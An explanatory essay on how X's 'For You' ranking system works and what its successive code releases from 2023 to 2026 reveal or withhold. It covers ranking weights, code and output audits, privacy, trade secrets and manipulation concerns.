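# What publishing the code of a ranking algorithm can and cannot show

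## How a ranking system decides what people see

A ranking algorithm is the whole system of code, trained models, settings and data that selects items for a user and puts them in order. Search engines, video sites, online shops and social media platforms all run one. Computer scientists call the kind behind a social media feed a recommender system. In the 2000s, Facebook and Twitter users saw only posts from accounts they subscribed to. Resharing later let posts travel from person to person, and in 2016 Twitter introduced an algorithmically ranked feed. On TikTok, the algorithm now does nearly all the choosing. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, traces this history in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Ranking matters even where a platform only reorders posts from followed accounts, because people stop scrolling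 before they have seen everything. Instagram reported that its users in 2016 saw just 30% of the posts in their feeds.

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its feed in several releases since 2023. People disagree about how much outsiders can learn from it, partly because they use "the algorithm" to mean several different things. This section starts by following a single request through the system.

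### Finding and filtering candidates

A request starts when someone opens the app or refreshes the feed. On X, the default feed is "For You", which mixes posts from followed accounts with posts from strangers. The documentation that X (2026) published with its code lists the steps. The system first fetches information about the viewer, chiefly the accounts they follow and their recent likes, replies and other actions. Then it retrieves candidates, meaning posts it may show. A service named Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from followed accounts. A second service, Phoenix, searches the rest of the platform. It represents the viewer and each post as a long list of numbers, computed so that a viewer and a post likely to interest them get similar lists, and it returns the posts whose lists are closest to the viewer's.

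A quick, rough selection comes before the careful one because no platform can score every post for every viewer fast enough. In 2023 Twitter said it handled roughly 500 million posts a day, from which it drew about 1,500 candidates for each request. The complete process ran some five billion times a day and took under 1.5 seconds on average. Posts that miss the rough selection are never scored, even if they would have scored well.

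The system next attaches details to each candidate, such as its text, its author's verification status and the length of any video. Filters then remove duplicates, posts over an age limit, the viewer's own posts, posts the viewer has already seen, and posts that come from accounts or contain keywords the viewer has blocked or muted. The remaining posts go to the ranking model.

### The score

A platform may want loyal users and advertising revenue, but nobody can measure how much a single post contributes to either. Platforms can measure what a viewer does after seeing a post, so ranking models estimate engagement, meaning the chance that the viewer will take actions such as liking the post, replying to it or sharing it. Each estimate is called a predicted action. X's documentation lists fifteen, including blocking the author and reporting the post. The number had grown to about sixty by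 August 2026, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of that month's code whose author traced it with the help of AI.

The system combines the predictions by multiplying each one by a fixed number, its ranking weight, and adding up the results:

score = sum of (ranking weight × predicted action)

In this invented example, a platform predicts only likes and replies, and gives a like a ranking weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. The model predicts that one viewer has a 20% chance of liking a photo of a friend's dog and a 1% chance of replying to it, so the photo scores 1 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.30. A quarrel about parking has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 and ranks above the photo, although the viewer is four times as likely to like the photo. If staff then cut the weight for replies from 10 to 2, without changing the model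 or the code, the photo scores 0.22 and ranks above the quarrel, which scores 0.13.

Ranking weights can be negative. X gives negative ones to blocks, mutes and reports, which push down posts that the viewer would probably dislike. These numbers are easy to misread. After the August release a claim went round that one report cancels 468 likes, because the ranking weights were −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like. But the formula multiplies probabilities, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, and it contains no count of the likes or reports a post has already collected. People report posts far less often than they like them, so a tiny predicted probability needs a large multiplier to have any influence. (Real reports might still affect a post by other routes, such as moderation or the training of the model.)

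Other platforms use a similar method. In 2018 Facebook adopted a measure called "meaningful social interactions". According to Narayanan's reconstruction from company descriptions and leaked documents, it was also a weighted sum of predicted likes, comments and similar actions, which Facebook then adjusted for how closely the viewer was connected to the poster. YouTube predicts how long the viewer will watch.

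### From scores to a feed

In X's August 2026 code, five adjustments follow the weighted sum and can change the order of posts. One lowers the scores of an author's posts after the first, so that the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Another multiplies by 0.75 the score of any post from an account the viewer does not follow, and of replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow. A third can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place, to find out whether anyone likes it. X's documentation says the company has removed every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics. That may be a fair description of the model's inputs, but people still chose these multipliers, which affect the feed considerably.

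The system then takes the 50 highest-scoring posts and checks whether it may show them. Some checks depend on visibility labels, which are tags that the platform attaches to a post or account and that can limit where it appears. A post can pass, be placed behind a warning, or be removed. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow face 26 additional checks, so some posts may reach only the author's followers. The system shows up to 35 posts and keeps the other 15 to replace any that are removed. It adds advertisements last, and may rearrange the ranked posts so that no advertisement appears next to content the advertiser would object to. If the viewer refreshes within three minutes, the system can reuse the stored scores and skip most of this work.

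### What "the algorithm" can refer to

At least seven things in this account go by the name of "the algorithm", and outsiders' access to them varies widely.

Source code is the written instructions that specify the order of the stages, the filters and the formula. Normally only the company's engineers can read it, and X is unusual in having published so much of its code.

Configuration values are settings that staff keep outside the code, such as thresholds, on/off switches and, often, the ranking weights. Staff can see the live values, while the public sees at most a copy from a particular day. Narayanan, commenting on Twitter's 2023 release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, noted that the ranking weights were not in the code because the company adjusts them too often. Twitter published them in a separate file, which it had already changed once by the time he wrote. The published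 weights still change. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (December 2026), Mick tracks the weight for "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, with three other values in between.

The trained model turns facts about a viewer and a post into predicted actions. It consists of parameters, which are numbers that a computer has learned from data. Usually only the company holds them, though X has released a miniature version of its model. Gregor Wiedemann, a social scientist in Hamburg, argues in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) that the system's preferences are now contained in these parameters. Earlier code referred explicitly to particular accounts and parties, whereas the newer model has learned from experience which posts attract reactions. Wiedemann also expects such a model to favour populist and right-wing content, because that content provokes so many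 reactions. He infers this from how the model learns, and only measurements of actual feeds could confirm it.

Training data is the record of past behaviour from which the model learns. Only the company has access to this record, and it can hardly publish it without exposing its users. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of their reactions to more than half a million videos.

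Live user data is the information the system looks up when it receives a request, such as whom the user follows, what they have just clicked and where they are. The company can see all of this data. Users know some of their own data, but generally not what the system has computed from it.

Companies run experiments that give different groups of users different versions of the system at the same time, so two people with identical habits may get differently ranked feeds. Staff know who is in which group, but users usually don't.

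Users' reactions to what they see feed the next round of predictions, and this loop makes a post's reach hard to calculate from its score. Users can see their own feeds, but only the platform can observe everyone's reactions. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warned against concluding that their reach grew by the same factor. It could have grown by less or by more, depending on the user and the post, and only Twitter could know. In his simulation of a post spreading through a network, cutting each user's chance of seeing the post by 10% barely changed its reach, but cutting it by 20% reduced its reach tenfold.

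### Code audits and output audits

Outsiders can examine a ranking system in two main ways. In a code audit, they read its source code. In an output audit, they record what the system shows and compare the results, for instance between two feeds or between groups of users. Researchers may collect these records from volunteers or from test accounts they run themselves.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, audited the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X released in 2025. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to what produced it. One of their examples is a reply by a user who pays for a blue checkmark, considered for the feed of a viewer who does not follow that user. The code showed that the reply must be less than 48 hours old, that the ranking model receives the author's checkmark as an input, and that two default multipliers of 0.75 then reduce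 the score to 0.5625 of its value. It did not show whether the checkmark raises or lowers the score, because that depends on a model not included in the release. Code audits are rare, and Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one, of news apps, had inspected source code.

Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes an output audit in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and their colleagues surveyed 715 X users on a standard scale of 19 personal values, then rated the posts in each user's "For You" and "Following" feeds on the same scale. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be amplified than posts that matched them. Amplification means how much more often people see something under the ranking than under a stated baseline, here the feed of followed accounts. The researchers attribute this result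 to the ranking's reliance on engagement, because people often reply to what annoys them. That fits the scoring formula, which counts a furious reply the same as a friendly one. But comparing feeds cannot separate the effect of the ranking weights from that of retrieval or the model. Bekavac and Mayer point out that such methods can establish that a system behaves in a certain way without explaining why.

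### Five questions for an overseer

Regulators, researchers, journalists and courts may want to oversee a ranking system, which requires accountability as well as transparency. Transparency means that information about the system is available. Accountability means that someone must answer for the system and that others can make them change it. Either can exist without the other. Anyone can read X's published ranking weights, but that gives them no power to change the weights. A regulator might force a company to withdraw a feature whose code the public has never seen. Bekavac and Mayer concede that their audit was possible only because X chose to publish, and they cite the complaint that audits leave the power to act with the audited firm.

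What an overseer needs to see depends on the question:

1. *What does the system reward, by design?* The formula, the ranking weights and the later multipliers bear on this most directly, provided they are the ones in use.
2. *What happened to this post or account?* This calls for the record of particular requests: whether the system retrieved the post, which filter or visibility label stopped it, what score it got. Low reach by itself proves little. Reach varies so much that people sometimes suspect suppression where there was none, and miss it where it occurred.
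3. *What does it show across the population?* One person's feed cannot answer this. It takes records from many users and a baseline to compare them with.
4. *What does it cause?* Here the comparison is with what would have happened under a different ranking, which usually requires an experiment. Facebook meant its 2018 formula to favour friends and family over media and brands. In 2019 it realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and Narayanan concludes that the change had done the opposite of what the company intended. The ranking weights alone would not have revealed that.
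5. *Who must answer for it?* The answer lies in laws, contracts and company structure, though technical evidence can help. If a harm came from a boost that the company built, and not just from what users posted, the company will find it harder to say that the responsibility lies with its users.

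## What X has published, what it withheld and whether the reasons hold

Twitter first published its ranking code on 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. Musk promised that any interested person would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". The company, which became X that summer, made further substantial releases in July 2023, September 2025, and January, May and August 2026. For most of that time outsiders had either no ranking weights or old ones. The August 2026 release, by far the most informative, included current weights.

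### The first repository, 2023 to 2025

The March 2023 release contained code from each main stage of the feed, with large gaps. Sol Messing, a researcher who studies social media, went through it within days and reported in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (2023) that it included the ranking code but lacked key settings, lists of inputs, model parameters and much of the code that finds posts from strangers. In an announcement quoted in the blog post *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, Twitter said it was withholding its training data and model parameters to protect users' safety and privacy. According to Social Media Today (2023), Twitter also wanted to protect its work against child sexual exploitation and manipulation.

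For that second reason, Twitter withheld most of the code for detecting posts that break the rules. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, Narayanan regarded this as a serious omission, because platforms increasingly demote borderline posts quietly instead of deleting them. Twitter had also just raised the price of bulk access to its data to about $500,000 a year, and Messing pointed out that researchers could no longer afford to check the code against real feeds.

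Musk said on the day of the release that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours and that substantial improvements would appear in the public code. Bekavac and Mayer found only two substantive updates in the repository's history, more than two years apart. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, is therefore wrong to state that the company never updated the 2023 code.

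The July 2023 update is useful mostly as a historical record. It contains the names and default values of many settings that later versions refer to without defining, including filters against posts from competitors' accounts. It also added a small boost for creators eligible to sell subscriptions.

In September 2025 X added 65,319 lines to the published code at once. The new code included a layer, which X can switch on or off, in which Grok, the company's large language model, labels each post as, for instance, spam, violent or low quality. Other parts of the system can act on these labels. X did not publish Grok's instructions or its definitions of those categories. It also withheld the live ranking weights. The code has 30 weights, all set to zero, and the real values come from elsewhere. The public therefore knew less about the weights than in 2023, when Twitter published them in a separate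 file.

### A new repository and its critics

On 10 January 2026 Musk announced that X would publish its new algorithm within a week and again every four weeks, with notes for developers. Later that month X published a rewritten system in a separate repository. The system centred on Phoenix, a model that used the same kind of neural network as Grok and did not need the older system's hand-engineered inputs. The code showed the order of the stages, the list of predicted actions and the scoring formula, but X left out the ranking weights "for security reasons".

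Researchers criticised the release as incomplete. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). He was troubled that the release gave the impression that people could use it for auditing or oversight when they could not. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the training data, because a model that learns from biased data may stay biased whatever else its designers do. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms at the University of Graz, had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs.

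Lazzaroni also told Engadget that the old system had counted real likes and shares, while the new one estimates how likely a person is to like or share a post. This overstates the change, because the 2023 formula already used predicted probabilities, according to the file that came with it. The new system calculates them differently. Thickstun rightly complains that more of the decision now takes place inside a neural network that even X's own engineers cannot easily interpret.

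The next release, on 15 May 2026, partly met Lazzaroni's objection. X supplied a small trained version of Phoenix, about three gigabytes, and a script that runs retrieval and ranking together. It also added code for classifying posts and placing advertisements. Outsiders could now run retrieval and ranking themselves, though on a model much smaller than the real one and still without the ranking weights.

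X had already fallen behind its four-weekly schedule by the May release. *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells data on X engagement, counted two commits (recorded sets of changes) in the whole repository on the day of that release. This suggests X published nothing between January and May, although developers can merge several commits into one, which hides the earlier steps.

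### The August release and the promises

On 15 July 2026, Musk promised that after a review for security vulnerabilities, X would publish its entire codebase "with no exceptions" and invite outside reviewers to confirm that the published code was the code in use.

On 13 August X expanded its published codebase to between 10 and 15 times its previous size. The Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"; Antipov, 2026) says the additions include the working ranking weights, the rules that limit a post's visibility, systems that score spam and abuse, and the code X uses to train and run Phoenix. X also began testing a tool that shows some users the visibility labels on their posts.

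The August release answered much of the criticism from January. The scoring formula is no longer "redacted", as Thickstun had put it, and researchers can read the filters that X had previously only named. X has still not met Foroughifar's request. It provided synthetic data and scaled-down configurations for experiments, so people can test how Phoenix learns but not what it has learned from X's users. Narayanan wrote in 2023 that two models that learn from the same data by different methods will usually behave more alike than two that learn from different data by the same method. If that is right, the August release, though large, lacks the data that does most to determine the feed.

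X has published updates to the code often since August. Mick, who advises people on how to gain followers and reads each release with the help of AI, followed several changes to the ranking weights during the autumn and described a release in early December that changed 211 files. By then X was updating the code at least as often as Musk had promised in January, after missing that target for most of the first seven months.

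The July pledge remains unfulfilled. According to Social Media Today, X described the August release as the code that affects visibility in the "For You" timeline, which is only part of what the company runs. Some of the ranking code is also unpublished. In December, Mick could not tell whether one new rule was in force because X had not published the switch that controls it.

### The ranking weights of 2023 and 2026

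The figures below compare the weights from 2023 with those for 13 August 2026. The 2023 figures come from the amended file reproduced in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. Most of the 2026 figures come from Antipov, and the two for time spent and mutual followers come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. A dash means that these sources give no matching number.

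| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follower | – | 20 |
| Reply that the author then reacts to | 75 | – |
| Quote | – | 5 |
| Send by direct message | – | 5 |
| Copy the link | – | 20 |
| Follow the author | – | 4 |
| Visit the author's profile and react to something there | 12 | – |
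| Open the conversation and like or reply | 11 | – |
| Watch half of a video | 0.005 | – |
| Each second spent on the post | – | 0.004 |
| Negative feedback (a single entry in 2023) | −74 | – |
| "Not interested" | – | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | – | −58.8 |
| Block the author | – | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The most visible change is in the weight given to replies. In 2023 a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. In August 2026 it counted ten times as much, or 40 times between people who follow each other. Copying a link also counted 40 times as much as a like. X seems to want posts good enough to pass on and conversation among people who already know each other.

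X's formula now also gives credit for each second it expects a viewer to spend on a post. This would have disappointed Narayanan, who welcomed the 2023 formula's apparent lack of any prediction about whether a viewer would pause over one. People stop to look at things they would never recommend, and a system that rewards pausing will show them more of the same. The credit is small, since 125 expected seconds count as much as one certain like. Outsiders could not have dated the change without the two published lists.

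Comparing weights across the years requires some care, because they apply to probabilities predicted by different models. A like still has a weight of 0.5, but if Phoenix assigns likes higher probabilities than the 2023 model did, they now add more to the score.

On 14 August, X's developers added a comment to the code correcting the claim that one report cancels 468 likes. They wrote that the predicted probability of a report is, on average, more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If the average probability of a like is *p*, likes add 0.5 × *p* to the average score, and reports subtract less than 234 × *p*/1,000, or 0.234 × *p*. Predicted reports therefore subtract less than half of what predicted likes add. The subtraction is much larger for a viewer who seems unusually likely to report a post.

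The 2023 ratios have been reported inconsistently. Engadget wrote in 2026 that a reply had been "worth" 27 retweets, and a reply that drew a response from the author 75. In the amended file the second figure is right, but a reply had 13.5 times the weight of a retweet and 27 times the weight of a like. Messing gave the same pair of numbers as Engadget in the week after the release, and Twitter amended its file during that week. *Twitter Ranking Factors & Process 2023* (2023) reproduces the amended list with the date 5 April. Messing may have reported an earlier version correctly, and later writers may have repeated the figure without checking the file again. Bekavac and Mayer give the ratios to likes, 27 and 150, which match the amended file.

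A worse error circulated in the first days, when Social Media Today passed on a list in which likes counted 30 times, retweets 20 times and replies once, nearly the reverse of the real order. Messing warned at the time that people were mistaking settings from a search tool, which helps to retrieve posts, for ranking weights. The numbers and code were authentic, but readers drew the wrong conclusion because they did not know which stage the numbers belonged to.

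### Facts that came to light through the code

Apart from the ranking formula, the 2023 code labelled posts by whether Elon Musk had written them and kept similar statistics for lists of prominent Democrats and Republicans. Engineers fed these statistics into the system they used to judge experiments. Messing thought this fitted press reports that staff worried about how any new feature would affect Musk's experience of the site. The code showed that Twitter tracked how Musk's posts performed, but not that the algorithm boosted them. Twitter deleted this part of the code within a day or so of its discovery, but it remains in the repository's history.

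The 2025 code contains a label for the political inclination of each post, whose values include left, right and neutral. Few users will have known about it. According to a comment beside the label in the code, it is used only for statistics and does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the released code that contradicts this.

In the August 2026 code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections. The filter removes certain posts from recommendations and treats posts from followed accounts differently. A comment above it quotes the Brazilian law that the filter is meant to satisfy. Antipov noticed a label reserved for emergencies that puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed. Antipov also noticed a civic integrity label that can confine a post to its author's own page.

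Published code can also disprove a rumour. In April 2023 people claimed that Twitter was demoting posts about Ukraine. Messing found that the code they cited was for Spaces, Twitter's live audio product, and had nothing to do with the ranking of ordinary posts.

Narayanan objects that a company could announce facts like these, such as the boost for paying subscribers, and spare users a search through the code. That is true of the boost, which Twitter had already partly advertised. It is harder to imagine the company volunteering that it kept statistics on its owner's posts. Engineers write code for each other, so publishing it exposes some decisions that nobody would have thought, or wished, to announce. Judging by these cases, I think this is the best argument for releasing code rather than a written summary.

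### What other companies disclose

Other large platforms offer written summaries. In June 2023, Meta published 22 "system cards" for Facebook and Instagram that explain in ordinary language what each feed predicts and which kinds of information it uses. TikTok described the main factors behind its feed in 2020 and has invited selected visitors to centres where they can inspect parts of its system. YouTube said in 2021 that it considers clicks, watch time, survey answers, shares, likes and dislikes. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. None of these descriptions gives the numbers that X's August release contains.

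Two leaks from search engines show what such descriptions can omit. In January 2023 someone posted about 45 gigabytes of source code from Yandex, the Russian search company, and readers found a list of 1,922 ranking factors in it. Yandex confirmed that the code was genuine but said it differed from the version in use. In 2024 internal documentation for Google Search became public by accident. It named some 14,000 attributes, including records of users' clicks and a measure of a whole site's authority. Google's representatives had for years denied or played down the use of both in ranking. Google acknowledged the documents and warned people against drawing conclusions from information that might be outdated or out of context. The warning was reasonable, because the documentation contained no weights and an attribute can exist without affecting anything. But the names alone raised doubts about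 some of Google's public statements.

### Privacy and trade secrets

X and its defenders can give three reasons for holding material back: users' privacy, trade secrets and the danger of manipulation.

Privacy is a convincing reason to withhold the training data and part of the model. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, Phoenix keeps a lasting representation of each user, learned from that user's behaviour. Publishing those numbers would mean publishing a kind of profile. But the ranking weights, Grok's instructions and X's definition of spam don't describe any individual, so privacy is not a reason to withhold them.

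Trade secrecy looks like a weaker reason to withhold material. Narayanan observes that systems that rank by engagement follow a well-known template. A rival who copied X's code would still lack its users and their data, and X has released the code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, even commercially. Bekavac and Mayer accept that any large platform will keep some of its ranking logic confidential, but they object that outsiders cannot tell whether a particular omission protects a secret, protects users or only spares the company embarrassment.

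### How a published rule changes behaviour

The danger of manipulation is the most serious of the three reasons, and the one X gave in January 2026 for leaving out the weights. *Strategic Classification* (2016), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, sets out the underlying problem mathematically as a game between two players. The "Jury" announces a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The "Contestant" sees the rule and changes the features the rule measures whenever acceptance is worth more than the trouble of changing them. The Jury wants to sort people by what they were like before they changed anything, so it needs a rule that still works after everyone has responded to it.

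Suppose that a platform promotes every post with a quality score of 10 or more. Each author will spend up to 3 units of effort to get a post promoted, and each unit raises the score by one point without making the post any better. Once the rule is public, everyone whose post would naturally have scored between 7 and 10 pushes it up to 10, and the platform promotes many posts it did not want to promote. If it raises the threshold to 13, only authors whose posts would naturally have scored 10 or more will make the effort to reach it. The platform again promotes the right posts, although good authors now have to waste some effort.

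How well this remedy works depends on how hard manipulation is for different users. If spammers with a thousand automated accounts can raise their scores more easily than honest authors can, a higher threshold will shut out the honest authors first. Hardt and colleagues found efficient solutions under one natural class of assumptions about this difficulty and showed that the general problem is much harder. Their result supports Narayanan's view that gaming is no objection in principle to transparency, because platforms can detect it and design rules that resist it. Narayanan added that this would be hard for a company that had dismissed so many of its engineers.

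X's ranking weights also give an author less control than the threshold in the example. An author who learns that copied links carry a weight of 20 knows what to aim for, but still has to write something that the model predicts a particular viewer will pass on. A published rule for detecting spam is more dangerous, because a spammer can test a message against it and adjust the message until it passes. Messing was already concerned in 2023 that the names of some safety labels might give scammers hints.

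### Evidence of manipulation

The most specific allegation of harm is CVE-2023-29218, a record in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It describes groups of Twitter accounts that unfollowed, muted, blocked and reported a target together to lower the target's reputation score, and dates such attacks to March and April 2023. Twitter published its code on 31 March. If the dates are right, some attacks happened before publication, and publication mainly helped outsiders understand why the method might work. The record does not measure how much reach any target lost.

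Comments in X's August 2026 code address the concern that a group could suppress a post by reporting it together. The developers write that a negative reaction mainly affects what X recommends to people who behave similarly, and that it counts for ranking only if the post appeared in the person's home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and then reports the post together should therefore have little effect on its ranking. This would prevent one obvious form of the attack, but it is the company's account of its own design, and X has published no test of it. Coordinated reports might also still have an effect through moderation or training.

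Attempts to exploit the published code are easy to find. After the January release, Engadget found a post with more than 350,000 views that advised people to "raise the vibrations of X". Thickstun said that nobody could derive such strategies from what X had published. On the day of the August release, Malk, in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, told readers that a single report could destroy a post. X's developers corrected that misreading a day later. Two weeks after that, Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, advised musicians and marketers on native video, "reply loops" and penalties for links. People plainly want such advice, but it is unclear whether any of it works. Some of it would be harmless even if it did. Mick, for example, tells people to answer those who reply to them and to write posts that suit their audience.

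X has been changing its rules as the theory would predict. On 19 November 2026 it added labels, at first switched off, for posts that press people to reply, share or click. By December the system was looking up these labels while it built the feed. According to X's description, a post labelled as fishing for replies gets no credit for the replies the model expects. People were begging for likes and replies long before any platform published a formula, and websites spent decades trying to please Google while its formula was secret, so the new labels don't by themselves show that publishing the weights in August encouraged such posts. To find out whether it did, someone would have to compare how common these posts were before and after 13 August, and X is best placed to do that.

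X's conduct weakens the case for keeping ranking weights secret. It withheld them in January for security reasons, published them seven months later, and kept publishing new values through the autumn. Either the danger was smaller than X had said or the company decided to accept it. The case for secrecy is stronger where a reader could use the code to test ways around the system, as with the exact thresholds of a spam detector. X has now published some of its spam and abuse systems as well, so it may soon learn how much that secrecy mattered.

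## What a reader of the code can establish, and where the code stops

Many early readers of X's code picked out single items, such as a ranking weight or a surprising label, and some misread them. Bekavac and Mayer tried to read the code systematically. Their findings concern the September 2025 release, and X has since rewritten the system, but their method should work on any ranking algorithm whose code an outsider can obtain. The review they cite includes only one earlier code audit, which covered 59 open-source news apps for phones.

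### Walking back from the timeline

Reading all 615,000 lines of code would take a very long time and still would not show the ranking weights, thresholds and instructions to Grok that X keeps elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer therefore work backwards from the finished timeline.

Bekavac and Mayer first list components to look for, such as Grok's labels, that are described as new or in use on X's help pages, on its transparency site or in posts by its executives. They use the company's statements only to guide the search. They base every claim about the code on the repository itself, fixed at one commit so that others can check the same lines.

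Next they open the code that assembles the timeline and follow its connections to each component on the list. Because a repository may contain code that nothing calls any more, they set aside any component the feed cannot reach. For each remaining component, they trace every signal it uses to a source inside the repository or to a dead end, which may be an outside service, an unpublished module or a configuration value that X sets elsewhere. Finally, they assign the component to one of four tiers, according to how much of it a reader can inspect.

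| Tier | What the reader has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | The multiplier for posts by accounts the viewer does not follow, which is 0.75 unless X overrides it |
| Interface only | The call to another system and the kind of answer it returns | The component that fetches Grok's labels for a post |
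| Opaque | A name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts |

"Parameter" in the name of the second tier means a configuration value, not a number inside a trained model.

For example, a reader can inspect the whole reputation formula. The system calculates a raw score from who follows whom, converts it to 130 + 5.21 × ln(raw score), and keeps the result between 0 and 100. The reader can work out that, within those limits, a tenfold increase in the raw score adds about 12 points (5.21 × ln 10). But in the 2025 code the reputation score can affect the feed only as an input to the ranking model, and nobody outside X can see what the model does with it.

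### One reply through the pipeline

In Bekavac and Mayer's example, a paying subscriber's reply passes through all four tiers when it is considered for the feed of someone who does not follow that subscriber.

A retrieval service must first find the reply. It merges posts from about 35 sources, but configuration values determine which sources run and how many posts each can contribute, and several sources search indexes that X has not published. A reader can therefore list the ways the reply might enter the system but can't tell which are in use. A reader can fully inspect the filters that come next. This code will certainly drop a reply that is three days old, because the 48-hour limit is written into it.

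The system then looks up the author's checkmark, a score for how well the post matches the viewer's interests and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels. All of these come from outside services, as do the predictions for 15 actions, which a model called Navi supplies. The reader can see the formula that combines the predictions, and the two multipliers applied afterwards, but not the numbers that go into them. Four more filters can remove the reply if Grok has labelled it as gore, adult content, spam or violence, but the code doesn't show how Grok assigns those labels. Finally, the system places the ranked posts among about twenty other modules, such as advertisements and suggested accounts, at positions fixed in the code. One of these modules, a video carousel, depends on a product that is missing from the release.

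The reader can be most certain about the simplest rules, such as the age limit, the removal of duplicates and the position of the modules, which apply to good and bad posts alike. The steps that distinguish one post from another mostly depend on something X withheld.

X withheld the values of its 30 ranking weights in 2025, but the code limits what they can be. The weight for a report must lie between −20,000 and 0, and the five weights for time spent on a post must lie between 0 and 1,000. So a predicted report could not help a post, and predicted viewing time could not hurt it, unless X used an override that the code also allows. The limits for 22 of the weights run from −10,000 to 10,000, so a reader could not tell whether those actions counted for or against a post.

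### The thirteen dead-ends

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead-ends in code that the feed can reach. Ten of them fall into the two least inspectable tiers.

Without the models and their ranking weights, nobody can say how much a paid checkmark counts in the ranking or which kinds of engagement X has set the system to maximise. A reader also needs the definitions behind Grok's labels to find out how its judgements shape moderation and how often they lead to legitimate posts being removed.

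The names are not a safe guide to the criteria. In September 2026 someone posted files from Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, and Bekavac and Mayer found that a list named "safety blocklist" included the websites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press. They also point out that publishing Grok's instructions and model would not make its labels reproducible, because an auditor who ran the same model on the same post might get a different answer. The system labels each post once and stores the result, so the auditor would also need the stored label to check a past decision.

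The remaining dead ends are lists and products that X maintains outside the release. The strangest is the evergreen table, which has existed since 2023. The 2025 code adds several extra routes by which evergreen content can reach people, including one that crosses national borders. All are off by default and have names that suggest experiments, and the video route runs only as a test whose results the system discards. If X switched them on, some posts would gain an advantage that users could not see. The release does not include the process that selects evergreen posts, so a reader cannot tell whether an editor, a formula or a commercial agreement puts them in the table.

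### A label that the system counts but does not use

A feature can exist in the code without affecting the feed. Grok labels posts by political inclination, but according to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer checked this by looking for any filter, multiplier or model input that used the label, and they found none.

They did find that, for each request, the code can record how many left, right and neutral posts it served, together with the viewer's user ID. This logging is off by default, and X has not published the live setting. The system also stores each post's left, right or neutral label, with other information about the post, in a cache for that viewer. Over time, such records could reveal much about a person's political interests. European data protection law gives special protection to data on political opinions, and the EU's Digital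 Services Act forbids platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people with such data. Nothing in the audit suggests that X does this, but services outside the release could read both the logs and the cache, so the published code is not enough to rule it out.

The comment is therefore accurate as far as anyone can check, but users would still have good reason to want to know about the counting. A reader who searched only for ways the label changed the ranking would have missed the counting.

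### Code that no longer runs

A repository can also mislead readers by containing too much. In 2025, X rebuilt the "For You" feed around a single new pipeline but left three pipelines from 2023, and their components, in the repository. These old files refer to 36 configuration values that the 2025 release does not define. The July 2023 version defines all 36, so Bekavac and Mayer concluded that the references were left over from an incomplete update, although they look exactly like dead-ends in the 2025 release.

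The 36 include filters against posts from competitors' accounts, and a rule, on by default in 2023, that let posts by verified authors reach viewers who didn't follow them without the usual sign of interest from someone those viewers did follow. The 2025 feed cannot reach the code that uses the filters or the rule, so an alarming story based on either would be out of date. Bekavac and Mayer say that without the reachability check they would have reported such findings themselves.

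The check follows the pipelines that the published code registers, which may differ from what X deploys. It also keeps code that the feed could reach if X turned on a switch, even if X never does. The researchers propose that X publish a list of the live pipelines with the code. This would take X very little effort and reveal no secrets beyond those already in the code.

### Which dead-ends the August 2026 release closes

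Bekavac and Mayer did not examine the rewritten system in X's 2026 repository, which appeared after they had begun, and X's help pages still pointed to the old one. Their list can be compared with descriptions of the newer code, but this is less reliable than tracing through the files. *Auf GitHub*, by the journalists Antipov and Pensler, describes what X added in August. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, lists what X still left out. In the table, "unclear" means that these accounts do not settle the matter.

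| Dead-end in the 2025 code | State after August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Live values of the ranking weights | Published, and updated since |
| On/off switches for Grok, Phoenix, evergreen routes and logging | Partly published |
| Navi, the ranking model in use in 2025 | Replaced by Phoenix |
| Phoenix, then switched off by default | Training and serving code published, live model parameters missing |
| Scores for how well a post matches a viewer's interests | More code published, live scores unclear |
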